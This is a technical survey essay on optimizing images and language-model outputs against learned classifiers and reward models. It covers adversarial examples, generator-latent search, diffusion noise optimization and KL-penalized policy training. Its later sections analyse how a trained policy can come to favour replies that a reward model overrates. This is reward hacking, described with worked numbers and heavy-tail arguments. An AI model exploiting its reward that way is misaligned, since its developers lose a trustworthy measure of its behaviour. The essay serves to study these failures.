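Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios are equal when the random change is very small. Such a change, u, shifts the score by the dot product of the gradient and u. If u has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change in the score is σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part is σ²‖∇f − ∇_on f‖², so σ² cancels in the ratio. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, both ratios are 9.98 / 11.23, or 0.89, with the original weights. They fall almost to zero when training removes the weights on the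 unused coordinates.

So a classifier is robust to small off-manifold changes if and only if it has on-manifold gradients. For larger changes, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves. The theorem describes the gradient at a photograph, but a long search soon reaches images that are not photographs, so the theorem explains the first steps of a search better than the endpoint.

A gradient along the manifold could still point toward a realistic but irrelevant change. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the part statistically independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. If cats and dogs appear equally often against every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

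They then consider the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the images arise. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives its probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) / (sum of p(x|j) over all classes j)

For an image off the manifold, every term on the right is zero, so the formula is undefined. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a slightly noisy version of the data, which gives every image some probability. They prove that the input gradients of this ideal classifier lie entirely on the signal. The gradient of log p(y|x) is the gradient of log p(x|y) minus the gradient of log p(x). In the simplest case, where the signal and distractor vary independently, the distractor contributes equally to both terms and cancels.

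The theorem is less reassuring when the background predicts the label, as water does for boats, because the background is then part of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a data set with many varied classes may have no distractor. Their classifier is ideal for predicting labels, but not necessarily for detecting what the labelers had in mind.

Ilyas and colleagues' finding raises a similar difficulty. If faint patterns help predict "bicycle", the best classifier for clean photographs should use them, and its gradients would contain patterns that people can't see. Adding noise to the data may resolve this, because enough noise drowns out faint patterns and leaves only the larger features that people also use. Robust training would then give recognizable gradients partly by discarding information that helps prediction. This would help explain why the robust networks in Ganz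 and colleagues' table are less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training should lead to on-manifold gradients, because training can reduce off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. They have not proved this, but they tested the prediction on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers with several methods, including gradient penalties and smoothing, and varied the strength of each. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed when they added random noise of a fixed size along the manifold or perpendicular to it.

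To judge how recognizable the gradients were, they compared them with a diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x|y), using an automatic measure of visual similarity. As the robust training became stronger, the classifiers passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
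| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The pattern was consistent across training methods. On 64-by-64 ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy and similarity when the training was too strong. More robustness therefore doesn't always help a search, because a classifier that doesn't respond to any small change also can't distinguish a cat from a dog.

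A separate test used handwritten digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

These measurements rely on imperfect substitutes. The autoencoder only approximates the manifold, and the diffusion model's gradient includes the distractor, which an ideal classifier's gradient would exclude. The similarity measure uses AlexNet, which is itself easy to fool. The general pattern is credible because it holds across methods and data sets, but the peak in the table may not be exactly where people would find the gradients most recognizable.

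### Robust networks alongside generators

Researchers now rarely use a robust classifier on its own to generate images. They more often combine it with a generator, as in the 2022 work on diffusion guidance, where guidance from a robust classifier produced better images than guidance from an ordinary one.

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, used such a classifier to correct a flow model, which turns random noise into an image through a series of small steps. They ran the steps backward from real photographs. In theory, running the model forward from an unfinished image on one of these backward paths should lead to a real photograph. They trained the classifier to distinguish these unfinished images from those the model normally produces. During generation, they used the classifier's input gradient to nudge the model's unfinished images toward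 those on the backward paths.

With five corrections, the Fréchet distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.34 to 3.47. When Bojan and colleagues left out adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections no longer helped consistently. But even here, a network trained to remove noise did better than the robust classifier, reaching 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven. Of the two, they tried only the denoising network on larger images.

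A robust network can also help when the optimization targets an ordinary classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make an ordinary classifier switch its answer, for example from "cat" to "dog". They searched the latents of a generator, so the images stayed fairly realistic. Earlier methods measured the size of a change by comparing pixels or an ordinary network's activations, and often returned an image that still looked like the original animal.

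Zaher and colleagues compared the activations of a robust network instead. They also began with a path that ended at a real image of the target class, then shortened it while keeping the classifier's new answer. On animal faces, all the methods they tested changed the classifier's answer in 92% to 98% of cases, so this measure did not distinguish them. To check whether the images themselves had changed class, they used a robust network to measure whether each result lay among real images of the target class. Their method scored 0.74, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier one. The test favors a method built on robust features, and starting from a real example probably helped too. Still, the robust network improved the result without anyone retraining the ordinary classifier.

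### Which attacks to train against

Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training. In Ganz and colleagues' table, the network trained against changes of length 0.5 is 60.82% accurate at that length and 18.81% accurate at twice that length. When each color value may change by up to 8/255, it is 19.63% accurate. A small image has 3,072 color values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change of length about 1.7, more than three times the length used in training. Training against larger changes would help, but would further reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

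Those figures come from small networks in 2023. Larger networks do better, but even the one with 71.07% robust accuracy in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 comparison misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255.

An attack that is too weak may also overstate a network's robustness. The search in adversarial training only approximates the worst change, and Madry and colleagues warned that their networks remained vulnerable to attacks that used gradients differently or used no gradients. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem when AlexNet resisted their weaker searches.

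Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, made a more basic objection in reply to Davis. Adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and the correct label for every altered input. For photographs, researchers meet both requirements by allowing only small changes and assuming that these don't change the label. In the case Davis cares about, the "attacker" is a highly capable AI system looking for outcomes that a learned score rates well. Dai doubted that anyone could limit what such a system might try. Developers also could not assume that a situation close to a good one, by some measure of distance, is good too.

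The training process could ask people to rate the unfamiliar situations instead. Dai thought this would be slow and expensive, because current methods need many examples. He also worried that human judgments have adversarial examples. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures suggest that they do, at least when people see pictures of animals briefly.

Dai suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, such as a reliance on fine detail, without removing the underlying difference from human judgment. Another commenter answered that this reliance shrinks as networks grow. When an object's shape and texture conflict, people classify it by shape 96% of the time, and one very large vision network does so 87% of the time. Dai was unsure whether size alone had caused the improvement. He added that a solution may come too late if the first very powerful systems have already learned the wrong values.

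A third commenter doubted that every useful category has a boundary smooth enough for a robust classifier. A tiny change to a business plan can turn a profit into a loss, so a score that ignored tiny changes would sometimes be wrong. Someone replied that a network can learn a boundary that isn't smooth. Standard adversarial training, however, requires smoothness at the scale of ε, because it gives every input within ε of a training example the same label as that example.

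## What strong search through a fixed generator still finds

The four views differ on where a classifier's errors lie. If adversarial optima exist only outside the natural-image manifold, a search through a good generator should avoid them with any classifier. If some of them are realistic images, a better generator won't help, because it can produce those images too. Researchers have tested this by searching the latents of a fixed generator. They have found realistic images that the classifier misclassifies, and latents that make the generator produce unrealistic images.

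### Errors on the data manifold

Nobody can write down a formula for the manifold of photographs, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses data whose manifold has one. The data are the two concentric spheres described earlier, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Every point exactly 1 from the center belongs to the inner class, so a search that moves back to that distance after each step stays on the manifold and finds only members of that class.

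After training on 50 million points, one of their networks classified 20 million new ones without a mistake. The search still found misclassified points on the spheres themselves. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about:

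Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. The distance is this small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. Even if all the errors sit in a single cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator.

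In 20 dimensions, roughly the number Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs, the same error rate allows a distance of about 0.5. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. The sphere experiments therefore prove that a classifier can have on-manifold errors that random testing misses, but they don't reliably indicate how common such errors are among photographs.

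Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used images closer to real ones. They wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. The program's settings act as the latents, so the manifold is exactly the set of images the program can draw. When they altered a letter's pixels until a classifier misclassified it, the change pointed almost straight off the manifold, and the nearest image the program could draw was nearly always the original letter. Altering the settings instead still produced misclassified letters, though these were much harder to find.

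They got similar results with handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, for which they had to train generators. A typical change removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. To keep the true label the same, they trained a separate generator for each class and limited how much the latents could change.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the classifiers made fewer test errors and the latent searches succeeded less often, but pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers conclude that an adversarial example on the manifold is an ordinary test error, which a search finds much faster than random sampling would. More training data should therefore reduce these errors.

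Their experiment with small photographs of faces was less conclusive, because the generator was weak and most of the misclassified faces did not look realistic.

### Realistic images that classifiers misread

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) tried the same idea on adversarially trained classifiers. Their generator takes a class label along with the latent. They set the label to one class, such as the digit 3, and searched for latents whose images the classifier assigned to a different class. A majority vote of five online workers then determined each image's true class.

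The table compares the results with those of attacks that slightly change the pixels of real images. The last column gives the share of misread images that people assigned to the intended class.

| Robust classifier for | Pixel attacks that succeeded | Generated images that people labeled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

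Both columns show that adversarial training against small pixel changes left many other errors in place, but they measure different things, so they don't show that one search is several times as effective as the other. The training covered only small changes to training photographs, and an image generated from scratch need not be close to any of them. Mathematical guarantees have the same gap. One digit classifier came with a proof that, for 94.2% of test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could alter its answer. Song and colleagues still found digits that it misread, and people labeled 88.8% of them as the intended digit.

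In the remaining cases, the generator had usually failed to draw what the researchers asked for. This happened most with the digit 1, which people recognized only about half the time. When workers saw a generated digit beside a real one, they correctly identified the generated one in about 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Song and colleagues explain the errors with the same sum that explains ordinary adversarial examples, using latent numbers instead of pixels. Suppose a latent has 128 numbers, and each changes the score by an average of 0.5 per unit. Moving every number by 0.1 in the helpful direction then raises the score by 6.4. With a generator, the sum has fewer terms, one per latent number instead of one per pixel, but 128 terms can still be enough to cause an error.

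Most of the errors were specific to one classifier. When Song and colleagues gave the misclassified digits to other networks, an ordinary network classified 92.7% of them correctly, and an adversarially trained network classified 93.7% correctly.

Later generators produced more realistic misclassified images. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used StyleGAN, which has separate latents for layout and color and for fine random detail. They made small changes to pictures of rooms, buildings, cars and cats until a classifier mislabeled them. The label chosen by a majority of people matched the true class for 99.2% of the misclassified images. Workers took 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images for real photographs, compared with 74.3% after changes to the fine detail and 70.8% after changes to layout and color. The larger changes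 made a few pictures unrecognizable.

Poursaeed and colleagues then added 100,000 misclassified images to 400,000 ordinary ones and retrained the classifier. The original classifier had misclassified every altered test image, and the retrained one got about 80% of them right. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, from 87.7% to 87.6%, whereas training against pixel attacks usually lowers it. This fits the view that these are ordinary errors, which more examples can correct. But all the test images came from searches against the original classifier, so a new search might find other images that the retrained one misclassifies, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues retrained LeNet.

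Recent studies with stricter tests have found less realism. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated how likely it was that each image had been modified. The study tested six published methods, three of which alter photographs with a diffusion model, and none produced images that passed as unmodified. In a test with eight participants, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) found that they judged 91.5% of untouched images to be original, but only 19.0% of those altered through a generative model's latents. The figure for an older diffusion method was 57.0%, so the outcome depends heavily on how the search works. These results show that a search through a generator can leave visible traces. But people can notice that a picture of a cat looks edited and still have no doubt that it is a cat, so a classifier that labels it as something else is still wrong.

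### Images on which two robust classifiers disagree

Gaziv and colleagues found that robust classifiers and people respond to many of the same small changes, but searched only near their starting images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) went further in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and looked for images that two robust classifiers confidently place in different classes. If people agree about such an image, at least one classifier must be wrong.

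An older study by Tal Golan, who also worked on this one, had searched pixel by pixel. When both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognize the results. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the latents of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. For an image x, classifiers p₁ and p₂, and classes A and B, they maximized:

log p₁(A|x) + log p₂(B|x)

The sum is high only if both classifiers are confident. If each gives its class a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.21, but if one of those probabilities drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −4.71.

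The search adjusted 130 numbers, 128 that made up the latent and two that controlled how BigGAN mixed the labels A and B. The researchers capped the latent's length at 11.5, just above the 11.3 typical of a random latent. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. In each round, it drew 22 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scored them, and then shifted and reshaped the distribution to favor candidates like the best ones. Each run lasted up to 500 rounds.

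Reznik and colleagues used four classifiers, which form six pairs, and eight classes, including lion, tailed frog, race car and garbage truck. They kept the three most extreme images for every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of classes, 1,008 in total. Sixty online participants each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes and stating how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

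The next table shows how often each classifier matched a person's choice on the images made with that classifier. "Accuracy under attack" is the classifier's accuracy when an attack can change each color value by up to 4/255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
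| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

The experiment's design fixes the average agreement at 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree and a person must side with one of them. Individual classifiers could still have differed. In a simulation in which people judged the images just as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored about 86%, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment, no classifier was clearly closer to people than the rest, although the most robust one withstood far more attacks than the least robust. A finer comparison that took confidence into account found a weak match with people for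 the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

Images made with other classifiers give a better measure of the gap between classifiers and people, because the average is not fixed for them. On those images, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. As in Song and colleagues' study, many of the errors were specific to the classifier that the search had targeted, but a smaller mismatch with people remained.

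Some of the images are also hard to call realistic. Reznik and colleagues found object-like forms in all of them, but some were ambiguous, and BigGAN normally receives one class label rather than a mixture of two. A person who chooses "lion" over "garbage truck" may be looking at an image that doesn't much resemble either. The study is therefore strong evidence that robust classifiers make confident errors on images a generator can produce, but weaker evidence that they do so on images that could pass for photographs.

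### Face neurons and faces

All these searches were designed to find errors. Someone who optimizes a learned score wants only a high score, so the search might find a correct image first. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, ran this kind of search on biological detectors, neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that fire more strongly for faces than for other objects. They showed a monkey images from a generator, recorded how strongly one neuron fired, and used an evolutionary search to find latents that made it fire more.

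The resulting images drove face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more. One neuron fired 64 times a second above its background rate for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces. People then judged whether each image contained a face and rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Images | People who saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
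| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

When people could describe the face-neuron images with any word, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% wrote "face".

The second row of the table matters most here because it shows that the generator could draw faces that people recognized. The generator's limits therefore do not explain why the search produced something else. The result was also hard to predict from the neurons' responses to natural images. Across 131 such images, face neurons tended to fire more for those that people rated as more face-like, but the evolved images evoked strong firing and got low ratings.

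This is close to the test Soares proposed when he asked for the most face-like image, and the result favors his side, but with some limits. Bardon and colleagues recorded from monkeys but collected the ratings from people, and monkeys may perceive the images differently. A brain also recognizes faces with many neurons together, so maximizing one neuron's response is more like maximizing a single unit in a network than maximizing the network's final output. Finally, this generator can produce much more than realistic pictures, and one limited to lifelike scenes would have excluded most of these images.

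### Latents outside the usual range

A generator can be relied on to produce realistic images only for latents like those it was trained on. If training draws a latent's 128 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the latent's length will almost always be between 9 and 13.5. Training corrects the generator's mistakes only on those latents. At a length of 30, the layers receive far larger inputs than any they received in training, and nothing keeps the output realistic.

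If the score is roughly linear in the latent, doubling the distance traveled in the best direction doubles the gain, so an unlimited search keeps moving toward longer latents. This is why Nguyen and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues, and Reznik and colleagues all limited their latents. The all-zero latent mentioned earlier is also atypical, but it produced a normal face because it lies in the middle of the training latents, where the generator can interpolate instead of extrapolating as it must for a very long latent.

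Limiting a latent's length excludes only some unusual latents. If all 128 numbers equal 1, the length is 11.3, which is typical. But their average is 1, while the average of 128 random numbers is usually within about 0.09 of zero.

Some latent spaces give the search much more freedom. StyleGAN first turns its random input into a list of 512 numbers and normally gives the same list to each of its 18 layers. Researchers can also give each layer its own list, for a total of 9,216 numbers. A search can then combine settings that rarely or never occurred together in training. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) states that a single list cannot reproduce most photographs faithfully, and that separate lists can express more images but give worse results when they are changed later.

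Christensen and colleagues also asked people to label photographs altered through the latents of a newer StyleGAN to fool a classifier. People often no longer saw the original class. The researchers' own method, which also changes the generator's weights, preserved the original class better.

Very strong guidance can push a diffusion model outside its usual range in a similar way. In the earlier example of classifier-free guidance, a strength of 3 turned predictions of 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.60. A strength of 30 gives 31 × 0.30 − 30 × 0.20 = 3.3. The noise in training has a standard deviation of 1, so 0.60 is an ordinary prediction and 3.3 is a very rare one. If many pixels receive corrections that large, the next step starts from an image unlike any the model learned to clean up, and its errors can build up. The saturated colors that Ho and Salimans saw are a mild form of this.

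Strong guidance can also make a classifier's wrong label correct by changing what the image shows. *NatADiff* (2025) describes a method that steers a diffusion model toward images that belong to one class but that a classifier assigns to another. The researchers kept the guidance low because higher settings sometimes put the second class into the picture.

### Optimizing a diffusion model's noise

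A diffusion model's random noise also works as a latent, and developers now search over it for images that a reward model scores highly. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this method in detail in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. The search maximizes r(M(z)), where M(z) is the image that the frozen model makes from noise z, and r is the reward. It starts from random noise, runs every denoising step, and sends the gradient back through all of them to adjust the noise. Each new image needs its own search.

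Many diffusion samplers also add fresh noise at each step, and the search can adjust that too. Stable Diffusion v1.5 normally starts from 16,384 random numbers, and these samplers add that many again at each step. With 100 denoising steps, the search controls about 1.6 million numbers, far more than the 9,216 in StyleGAN's larger latent space.

Tang and colleagues found that the plain search sometimes produced high-reward images that the original model would almost never make. They expected typical noise to give typical images, so they added a penalty for noise with patterns that a random draw would almost never produce, such as an average far from zero.

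Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *MIRA* that this penalty on noise is not enough. They asked for a picture of a fly and optimized it for a learned score that predicts how attractive people find an image. Even with the penalty, the search produced a high-scoring picture without a fly. Rewarding darkness made the image almost completely black and removed the white cat in the prompt, and rewarding a small file size made the image nearly blank.

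The black and blank images are a different kind of failure from the missing fly. A black image really is dark, so that reward correctly measured what the researchers specified, but they mistakenly left the prompt out of it. The same omission explains the missing fly, though in that picture the learned score may also have misjudged the image's appeal.

Zhai and colleagues explain the failures by proving that two similar noise inputs can give very different images. This explanation is incomplete, because a very different image can still be good. A likelier cause is that typical noise inputs can produce nearly every image the model can generate, including its rare mistakes. If one random input in a billion gives a bad image with a high reward, that input may look just as random as the others, in which case no test of the noise can detect it.

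Their own method, MIRA, replaces the penalty on noise with a penalty on the image's drift from what the model would have made from the original noise. The objective becomes:

reward − β × drift

The drift takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so MIRA estimates it from the size of the model's denoising corrections in the two runs. This estimate is rough, because two quite different images could have corrections of the same total size. However, an independent measure gave a consistent result. MIRA scored 0.063 and Tang and colleagues' method scored 0.281, where lower scores mean the images are closer to the original model's.

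In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to those from Tang and colleagues' method in 80.3% of comparisons. With SDXL, a larger diffusion model, the figure fell to 55.75%. The better generator may have made the older method less likely to fail, but the reward and prompts also differed.

MIRA, which searches through 1.6 million numbers, has a smaller advantage over simpler methods. One alternative generates 50 ordinary images and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward was the attractiveness score, a fairly sensible learned measure, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to this method's in only 53% of comparisons at equal computing time. Another method, which steers several images at once during generation, beat MIRA in 62% of comparisons on the same score. When the reward was darkness or brightness, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to both methods about 80% of the time.

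### What the generator passes on

In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the generator removes everything pixel search gained from the unused coordinates. But it doesn't change the background's weight of 0.5, because realistic images differ in their backgrounds.

Adding a preference for likely images reduces this error, but not by much. Suppose the object and background values average zero, each with a variance of one, and have a correlation of 0.5. An image with an object value of 1 and no background is only about seven times as likely as the equally high-scoring image with no object and a background value of 2.

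A search that balances the score against likelihood ends at an image with 1.25 units of object for every unit of background. The background supplies 29% of the score, up from 20% when the search followed the gradient through the generator without considering likelihood. Realistic pictures of the object usually include the background, so favoring realistic images adds more of it.

People would probably accept that image, since the object is still there. The error becomes more serious once the generator can't make the object any clearer, because adding background is then the only way left to raise the score. A better generator would produce fewer broken pictures, but it could also produce more of the unusual, realistic scenes that a classifier gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues' results suggest giving the classifier more training images instead, including images of water without a boat.

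## Whether training a policy resembles searching a generator

Most of the searches described so far adjust only the generator's input. A language model is also a generator, because it produces each possible reply to a prompt with some probability. An optimizer could search those replies for one that a reward model rates highly, but developers more often train the language model, adjusting its weights until it produces highly rated replies on its own. With the usual penalty on drift from the starting model, the ideal result has the same formula as guided sampling from a diffusion model. Actual training can produce a different result, partly because the model learns only from the replies it samples.

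### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply x, π(x) the trained policy's probability of giving it, and r(x) its reward. The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, KL(π‖π₀), is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's own replies. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The usual objective is:

average of r(x) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

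The number β is the price, in reward, of each nat of drift. To find the best policy, define:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels:

objective = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. It is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(r(x)/β) and then rescaled.

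Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a starting belief updated by evidence. Suppose the reward r(x) is log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that reply x has some property y, such as being inoffensive. Then e^(r(x)/β) = p(y|x)^(1/β), so the best policy is proportional to π₀(x) · p(y|x)^(1/β). Classifier guidance with a guidance scale s of 1/β is meant to sample from the same distribution, which at β = 1 is the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

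As β falls toward zero, the best policy gives only the highest-rated reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, so a loss of variety doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its reward model.

The formula also gives the point at which an exploit, a reply that the reward model rates far too highly, starts to dominate the policy's output. Suppose one reply in a million is an exploit with a reward of 10, and every other reply gets 0.

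| β | Multiplier e^(10/β) | Exploit's share of replies | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.72 | 1.08 million | 52% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

A policy that gives only the exploit has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Its reward is 10 and its KL penalty is 13.8β, so the two are equal when β is about 0.72. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 changes the exploit from a rare reply to nearly the only one.

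Developers lower β to get more of the good replies. Suppose 1% of the starting model's replies are better than the rest and earn a reward of 5. As β falls, their share peaks at 83%, again at a β of about 0.72, where the exploit accounts for about 8%. At β = 0.5, the good replies have fallen to 31% and the exploit has risen to 69%. The best β depends on how rare the exploit is and how highly the reward model scores it, and developers usually know neither in advance.

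### Limiting how much any one reply can gain

A KL penalty limits a policy's average drift from the original model, so the policy can concentrate all the permitted drift in a single reply. Some simpler methods limit how much the probability of each reply can increase.

One method, called best-of-n, is to sample n replies and keep the one with the highest reward. A reply can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by at most n. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million exploit is chosen at most 0.1% of the time.

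Researchers often give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely replies, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every reply is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat.

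For 1,000 samples, the formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. A policy with the same divergence, all of it from making the exploit more likely, would produce the exploit 48% of the time, compared with 0.1% for best-of-n. The KL divergence alone is therefore a poor indicator of how often a policy exploits its reward.

The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit for the reverse divergence, which averages over the starting model's replies instead of the policy's. For n samples this limit is n − 1 − log n, or about 992 nats when n is 1,000. It is this large because best-of-n makes the starting model's poorer replies almost impossible.

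MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a related proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Her "quantilizer" ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%, so it makes each of those actions 100 times as likely and never takes the others. Its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, whatever the harms are and however wrong the ranking is. It would choose the one-in-a-million exploit once in 10,000 times. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

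This guarantee is useful only if 100 times the base distribution's expected cost is still acceptable. Over 1,000 independent choices, the 0.01-quantilizer has a 9.5% chance of choosing the exploit at least once, compared with 0.1% for the base distribution. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### Small drift with a large error

In the one-in-a-million example, the exploit takes over only once the policy's KL divergence is large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can disappear if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the reward as a reply's true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. With such errors, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero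 as you like, while their true value is no better than the starting model's.

The proof uses a high threshold t and shifts a little probability onto the replies whose error exceeds it. If their total probability becomes 10/t, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the initial probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with that for a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

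| Threshold t | Share of replies above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward from rarer and more extreme replies with almost no penalty. The penalty never shrinks with the light tail, because extreme replies are so unlikely to begin with. The formula for the best policy also fails under heavy tails, because Z is infinite for every β.

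Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards were mostly close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would drift 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

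That is reassuring about those two models and that search, but the search could test only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails also guarantee a good result only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it is not. For example, replies with large errors may have features that people dislike.

The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward rules them out, because no reply can then make up for its rarity with an enormous reward. But a cap can create a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

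### A generator that changes as it learns

Policy training changes the generator itself, so a reply that was unlikely at the start can become likely. Each update changes which replies the model samples, and those replies determine the next update. Nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point unless developers save a copy of the starting model and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

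Some algorithms limit each update instead. PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, discourages probabilities from moving far from those of the policy that produced the latest samples. This slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves. If each round raised the exploit's probability by 20%, it would go from one in a million to near certainty in 76 rounds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts this stepwise limit as an implicit form of KL regularization, along with stopping the training once the total divergence reaches a threshold. Stopping is more dependable because it limits the total divergence.

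The formula for the best policy also assumes that training accounts for every reply's reward, however rare the reply. But training uses only the rewards of replies the model samples. If a run samples 50,000 replies to a prompt, a one-in-a-million exploit has about a 5% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, its reward has no direct effect, even with β at zero.

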